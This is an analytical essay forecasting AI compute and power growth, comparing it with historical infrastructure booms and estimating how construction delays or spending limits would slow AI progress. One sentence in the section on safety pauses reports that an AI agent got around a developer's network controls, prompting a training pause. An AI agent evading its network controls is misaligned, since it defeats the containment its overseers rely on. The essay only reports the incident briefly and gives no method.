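Quarterly chip sales are the best evidence on whether supply has slowed, because they cover the whole world and show changes early. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that sales grew at a rate of about 6-fold a year in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since. So growth slowed sharply, but nearly three years ago. The 2023 rate followed the release of ChatGPT, when sales started from a low base, and no supplier could have sustained it.

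Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. With only about eleven quarters of data, even a real slowdown might not be significant yet. Epoch AI notes that the apparent slowing could also reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. Google's chips were between generations at a different time, and their maker, Broadcom, doubled its shipments from the second to the third quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That is about half of what all companies combined sold in the last quarter of 2025.

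Growth in the total stock of chips will slow over the next few years even if sales keep growing 2.5-fold. The stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, so about 13 million of them were new. Ignoring old chips that owners retire, the next two years would look like this:

2026: 20 + 33 = 53 million, growth of 2.7-fold
2027: 53 + 83 = 136 million, growth of 2.6-fold

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock of AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Someone who compares that with a future figure of 2.6-fold might conclude that a shortage had begun to limit growth, when the average had fallen only because the surge of 2023 counted for less in it.

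Records for single sites are even easier to misread. Epoch AI's list shows Colossus 2 setting a record of 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, with no larger site until one reaches 2 million in October 2027. If that is right, the record will not change for 15 months. It should then rise to 3.7 million by January 2028, which is a doubling about every ten months over the full 18 months. That is somewhat slower than before, but anyone checking the record in the summer of 2027 would think growth had stopped.

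Computing power at the largest site grows 3.3-fold a year and its electrical power grows 2.3-fold. Computing power per watt therefore grows about 1.4-fold a year (3.3 / 2.3 ≈ 1.4), which agrees with the known 40% yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of AI hardware.

### Power for all AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could draw 30 GW, the figure usually given for AI's total power. If only 60% to 80% of their computing power was installed, the installed chips could draw about 18 to 24 GW, or a little more because older chips need more power for the same work.

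The same method gives a growth rate. The chips sold from 2022 to September 2024 in Epoch AI's table have a combined rating of about 4.1 GW, or 10.3 GW with the same overhead factor of 2.5. Capacity grew 2.9-fold in the 15 months to the end of 2025, or about 2.3-fold a year. The table leaves out chips from before 2022, so the true rate was probably slightly lower, but it was still well above the 1.6-fold a year used in earlier projections of AI's total power.

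### The comparison with railways and electricity

We can now compare AI with the earlier infrastructure using physical quantities for both. The IEA estimates that data centers of all kinds used 415 TWh of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025.

| What grew | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| American electricity generated, 1902–1930 | 11% |
| American electricity generated, 1902–1912 | 15% |
| Electricity used by all data centers, 2025 | 17% |
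| British railway miles, 1844–1850 | 21% |
| British railway miles, 1848, the fastest year | 35% |
| Electricity used by AI-focused data centers, 2025 | About 50% |
| Rated power of AI chips sold, 2024–2025 | About 130% |
| Computing power of AI chips sold, 2025 | About 200% |

Data centers as a whole are growing about as fast as American electricity did in its early years. The part used for AI is growing faster than British railways did at the height of their boom. So the strong claim fits the physical growth of data centers in general, but not that of AI.

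The difference between 17% and 50% is a matter of shares. If data centers that do other work grew by 5% in 2025, AI's share of the electricity in 2024 must have been

(17 − 5) / (50 − 5) ≈ 27%

As that share rises, the total will grow faster even if AI's own growth rate stays the same. At the same two rates, the 17% would become about 21% in 2026.

The gap between the 50% growth in AI's electricity use and the 130% growth in the rated power of its chips is harder to explain. Installation delays alone can't account for it, because a constant delay doesn't change a growth rate. The chips may have run further below their rated power than before, or the IEA's category may include a lot of older equipment whose electricity use grew slowly. One of the estimates could also be wrong. AI's physical growth in 2025 was probably between the two figures, and even the lower one exceeds the growth rate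 of every historical case in the table.

Computing capacity grew faster still because energy efficiency improved by 40% a year. Even if the electrical power for AI chips grew by only 17% a year, computing capacity would grow by 64% (1.17 × 1.4 ≈ 1.64).

A defender of the strong claim could fairly reply that AI is still small, and small things can grow quickly. The extra 70 TWh that data centers worldwide used in 2025 equals 8 GW running all year, whereas American developers alone added about 60 GW of gas plants in 2002. AI has so far not required anything unprecedented from the power system, so its growth up to 2025 is weak evidence that it can keep the same pace at ten times the size.

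The burden is already heavier in some places. S&P Global (2026) forecast in May that data centers' demand in 2026 would rise by 35.9% on the Texas grid, to 13.5 GW, by over 50% in Ohio and Iowa, and by more than 100% in Indiana. These growth rates match or exceed those of the British boom, and the same power systems must also serve other customers.

### Other reasons for fast or slow growth

Construction time is probably the biggest problem in interpreting the current data. A site that opened in 2026 usually broke ground in 2024 or 2025, when its developer also ordered much of the equipment. The longer waits for turbines and the local refusals of 2026 will mostly affect sites due in 2028 or later. Steady growth through 2026 is therefore weak evidence of whether those shortages will limit later growth.

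Safety pauses at AI companies could be mistaken for signs of a shortage. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and in late September it paused training of its most capable models again after an agent got around its network controls. Anthropic also stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. These pauses leave chips unused and delay new models, but they don't reduce the number of chips or the power available to run them.

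Their effect on total computing is small. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's running AI capacity at the end of 2025. If all of it had stood still for two weeks, the world would have lost about half a percent of a year's computing:

0.125 × 2 / 52 ≈ 0.5%

The effect on the largest training runs could be much greater, because only a few companies attempt them. If no record-breaking run appears in late 2026 or early 2027, the pauses will be at least as likely an explanation as a lack of electricity.

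Government policy and accounting also affect the sales figures. American export controls removed most of China's demand for Nvidia's best chips, which may have left more for other buyers without changing total production. Chipmakers report sales by fiscal quarter, sometimes before data center owners receive the chips, so the timing of invoices can make a single quarter look weak or strong.

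## Turn a construction delay into a forecast of AI progress

A forecaster who knows that a data center will open a year late still knows little about when better AI models will arrive. The AI developer may have other sites or be able to rent more of the world's chips, and better algorithms may make up for some of the missing computing power.

### How two earlier forecasts turned out

In August 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030. They considered four possible limits:

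| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or their equivalent) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | — | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

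Latency limits training because a model learns from batches of data one after another, and each batch takes some minimum time no matter how many chips work on it.

The study concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power was likely to be the first limit, followed by chips. That size continues the trend from the largest runs of 2024 for six more years:

5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹

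Power came first because the margin was thin. The 2030 run would be about 5,000 times the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose training cluster needed 27 MW. Sevilla and colleagues expected better chips to cut the power needed fourfold, less precise numbers to halve it, and longer runs to spread the work over three times as many days:

27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

On the supply side, they expected US data center capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW, with other work using 60 GW of the 90. If one developer controlled a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into a single run, that run would have about 8 GW.

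The training runs with public estimates are ahead of the study's path, which passes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Grok 4, released that year, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is still the largest known run, according to Epoch AI. Growth of 3.3-fold a year from there would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030. But the companies have not disclosed the size of their 2026 runs, and they have not always prioritized bigger runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. Instead, it reversed the trend after the disappointing release of GPT-4.5, which is a reason for smaller runs unrelated to power.

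The study's power forecast was probably too low. It projected that American AI data centers would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030, which implies about 6.5 GW at the end of 2025. By then, companies had installed AI chips that could draw roughly 18 to 24 GW worldwide. If half of that capacity was in the United States, the country was well ahead of the forecast. Power also may not have been the first limit, since memory and chip packaging were scarce too.

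Some forecasts of computing's electricity demand have been much further off. Lovins (2025) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that the American coal industry claimed in 1999 that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. Many officials believed it, and investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants. By his figures, data centers used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024, less than a tenth of the predicted share, although this excludes computers in homes and offices.

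The 1999 claim overestimated how much power each computer and its share of the network used. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the figures at the time and found that the claim overstated the Internet's consumption about eightfold. Computers then became more efficient, so electricity use grew far more slowly than the number of machines.

Analysts are less likely to repeat this error in forecasts for the next year or two, because they can count the AI chips sold and look up their power ratings. Longer forecasts still depend on future demand for AI. Lovins thinks demand could again fall short of forecasts, leaving hundreds of billions of dollars of unneeded construction.

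### The lead-time argument

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, also at Epoch AI, argued that growth in computing would soon slow because large projects take longer to produce results. They defined lead time as the time from planning a project to deploying the resulting AI model.

| Main task | Investment by one developer | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
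| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for one such increase, then see whether the resulting models earn money before paying for the next.

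The argument depends on investors waiting for one round of data centers to produce results before ordering the next. If they ordered sooner, long lead times would not slow total growth much, as with the British railways.

If they do wait, the effect is large. At fourfold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes

ln 10 / ln 4 ≈ 1.66 years

With one more year it takes 2.66 years, which corresponds to growth of 10^(1/2.66), or about 2.4-fold a year.

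Edelman and Ho's example implies a greater slowdown. They estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing, which would reach $1 trillion around 2030 if it grew 2.2-fold a year. They expect longer lead times to push that date to around 2035. But going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is only about 1.8 tenfold steps, so an extra year per step would add less than two years. They say the delays accumulate, which could mean one extra year for the first step and two for the second, but that still adds less than three years. A five-year delay requires about 2.7 extra years per step, which would cut fourfold annual growth to about 1.7-fold.

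Their closing caveat, by contrast, implies faster growth. They write that lead times might grow by only four months per step "instead of 8 months", although the rest of the article uses a year. Growth would be 2.7-fold a year with eight months and 3.2-fold with four. The argument is therefore compatible with anything from a mild slowdown to a severe one, and 2.4-fold is a reasonable middle value.

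Investors do not seem to have waited so far. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is faster than the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho expected to slow. Their argument also concerns a developer's total computing, and they note that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers moved chips to them from other work.

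### When the leading developers run out of room

AI developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's supply of chips grows, as long as they can take chips from other users. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. Its September estimates for those three plus Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% to 51% of the 12 to 16 million running worldwide.

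If a developer's computing grows by a factor of *d* a year and the world's by *w*, its share goes from *s* to *S* in

ln(S / s) / ln(d / w) years

OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and both keep up that rate, while the world's stock grows 2.6-fold. They would reach 80% in

ln(0.8 / 0.2) / ln(4 / 2.6) ≈ 3.2 years

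or early 2029. If all five developers grew fourfold from a combined 38%, they would reach 80% before the end of 2027. After that, their computing could grow little faster than the world's, so their growth would fall from fourfold to about 2.6-fold a year even if no shortage had got worse.

Dean (2025) used the same reasoning in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. He expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5-fold, so that company's computing power would grow 3.4-fold. He forecast 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that companies had bought by then. After 2027, he expects a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip production from 65% to about 25% a year. He also expects chips to improve by 35% a year, so the computing power of new chips would then grow about 1.7-fold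 a year (1.25 × 1.35 ≈ 1.7). TSMC has since announced several new factories, so this estimate may be too low.

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, expects a sharper fall because developers will run out of money. The computing power of the largest training systems rose about 160-fold from 2022 (GPT-4) to 2026 (the Abilene campus), or 3.55-fold a year, while their cost rose 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. Unless AI has become an enormous commercial success by then, he expects spending to stop rising. Computing power would then grow only as computing gets cheaper, at 1.4-fold a year, and developers would need until about 2050 to repeat the increase of 2022 to 2028.

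A commenter on Nesov's post estimated the later rate at 1.56-fold, because factories would keep expanding and chipmakers would have to accept lower profits. Computing per dollar has also improved faster than Nesov assumed, by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. About 1.5-fold a year therefore seems a better estimate of growth if spending stays flat.

Growth in the total stock of chips would slow more gradually. If sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then froze, the stock would still grow 1.9-fold the next year and 1.7-fold the year after.

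### From computing to progress

Suppose a model's capability rises with the logarithm of its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much a developer gets out of each FLOP. Every tenfold increase in the product then adds the same amount of capability, so the pace of progress is proportional to

ln(growth in computing) + ln(growth in efficiency)

If efficiency triples every year, a fall in computing growth from fourfold to 2.4-fold leaves

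(ln 2.4 + ln 3) / (ln 4 + ln 3) ≈ 79%

of the former pace. By this measure, growth in computing falls by 40% but progress slows by only 21%. After four years, AI would be about ten months behind the old trend.

The result changes a great deal if algorithmic progress depends on computing. In the last column of the table, efficiency gains slow in proportion to the logarithm of computing growth.

| Yearly growth in computing | What it represents | Pace if efficiency still triples | Pace if efficiency gains slow too |
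|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | Past trend | 100% | 100% |
| 2.4-fold | One extra year per tenfold step | 79% | 63% |
| 1.7-fold | Edelman and Ho's 2035 date | 66% | 38% |
| 1.5-fold | Spending stops rising | 61% | 29% |

Other assumptions matter less. In the 2.4-fold case, the 79% becomes 75% if efficiency doubles every year and 86% if it grows tenfold every year. If computing had been growing fivefold a year before the slowdown, which is Epoch AI's current estimate for training runs, the same fall to 2.4-fold would give 73%.

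The logarithm is a simplification that recent progress does not fit perfectly. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. Reasoning models use more computing per answer because they work through a problem at length first, but the growth of training compute did not speed up to match. One new method therefore changed the pace of progress by more than any slowdown in the table would. A forecaster can't count on another such method or rule one out.

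### Does algorithmic progress need more computing?

Progress from new research ideas could require more computing in two ways. Researchers need chips to test ideas by training models. Some ideas also help more in large training runs than in small ones, so their full benefit appears only as runs grow.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence for the second effect. They removed design improvements from small language models and measured how much more computing the models needed to perform as well as before. Most improvements saved less than half the computing, and the saving was about the same at every model size they tested.

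The switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which underlies today's language models, saved more computing at higher levels of performance. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one. Extending these trends to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more at larger scale.

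The 88% doesn't measure how much future progress would stop if computing stopped growing, because transformers were already better at small scale. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the scaling experiments, in which the largest transformer had only 29 million parameters. The data end in 2023, before reasoning models.

If later improvements also depend on scale, the standard way of measuring algorithmic progress has to change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) normally assumes that better algorithms add the same amount of capability at every level of computing power. In its alternative model, better algorithms can also increase the capability gained from each tenfold rise in computing power. A developer whose computing power grows slowly would then gain less from the same algorithmic improvement.

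The evidence on experiments is more divided. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily AI companies can replace computing with research work. In its main model, they can do so easily, which supports the 79% in the table. A second model accounts for useful experiments getting larger as frontier models do. In that model, extra research work can hardly replace computing at all, which supports the 63%. Both estimates rely on limited data about companies' research computing and wages, so neither should carry much weight alone.

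AI systems may supply more of the research work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress could speed up without any growth in computing if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents launched, and they think it is rising. A gain below 15% can still offset part of a slowdown in computing, while a larger one could accelerate progress despite the slowdown, unless researchers lacked the chips to test their ideas.

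### A model of time horizons

The most direct published forecast is *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). It uses the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

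In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and efficiency improves only through experiments that use computing. Both the horizon and OpenAI's research computing grew at steady rates in those years. Under these assumptions, the horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of computing, so halving one halves the other. The last column of the table uses this relationship. If growth in computing fell from fourfold to 2.4-fold, the horizon's doubling time would rise from seven months to about eleven.

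They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, under which growth in computing slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, an AI system that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years instead of four. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

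The model gives researchers no separate role, which rules out AI speeding up its own development. In a version with human researchers, halving the growth of computing reduces the growth of the horizon by 45% instead of 50%, so human labor makes little difference to the result. The relation between computing and the horizon matters more. It was fairly steady in the two families of language models tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with some flattening at the top. If that flattening is real, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

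Researchers also disagree about how soon a slowdown in computing would affect AI progress. Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to adjust within months. Another commenter on Nesov's post guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding chips and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve, because companies would learn to use their existing resources more efficiently. On that view, a slowdown in computing by 2029 would become obvious in AI models only in 2031 or 2032.

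### A short procedure

1. Find out how much capacity had a good chance of opening on time, and how much of it will be late.
2. Work out the change in total AI capacity, allowing for chips that owners can move to other sites.
3. Decide whether the delay happens once, stays the same each year or keeps lengthening.
4. Multiply growth in power by the improvement in chips, and check how much room the leading developers have to increase their share.
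5. Convert the result into progress twice, with and without an effect on algorithms.

For example, suppose that AI data centers are due to grow from 50 GW to 100 GW in 2028, but a quarter of the new capacity opens a year late. Capacity reaches 87.5 GW by the end of the year, so it grows 1.75-fold instead of twofold. If a quarter of the next year's additions also opens a year late, capacity reaches 175 GW instead of 200 GW. It is still 12.5% below plan, but growth is twofold again.

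With chips improving by 40% a year, computing grows 2.8-fold a year, so it is behind schedule by

ln(1 / 0.875) / ln 2.8 ≈ 0.13 years

or about seven weeks. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year regardless, AI capability is only about three weeks behind. A forecaster who mistakes late sites for a lower growth rate would expect the gap to widen every year, which happens only if a larger share of sites is late each time or the delays get longer.

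Adding up overlapping delays is another common error, because a site waits only for the slowest of them. Likewise, if lead times would limit a developer to 2.4-fold growth and the world's chip supply would limit it to 2.6-fold, the developer grows 2.4-fold. Applying both proportional reductions to the original fourfold growth would give about 1.6-fold, which counts much of the slowdown twice. Some forecasts, such as the IEA's, already allow for shortages, so adjusting them for shortages again also double-counts.

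The largest errors come from treating a connection queue as a forecast. Someone who expected all 474 GW requested in Texas to come online would mistake the withdrawal of speculative requests for a collapse in AI construction.
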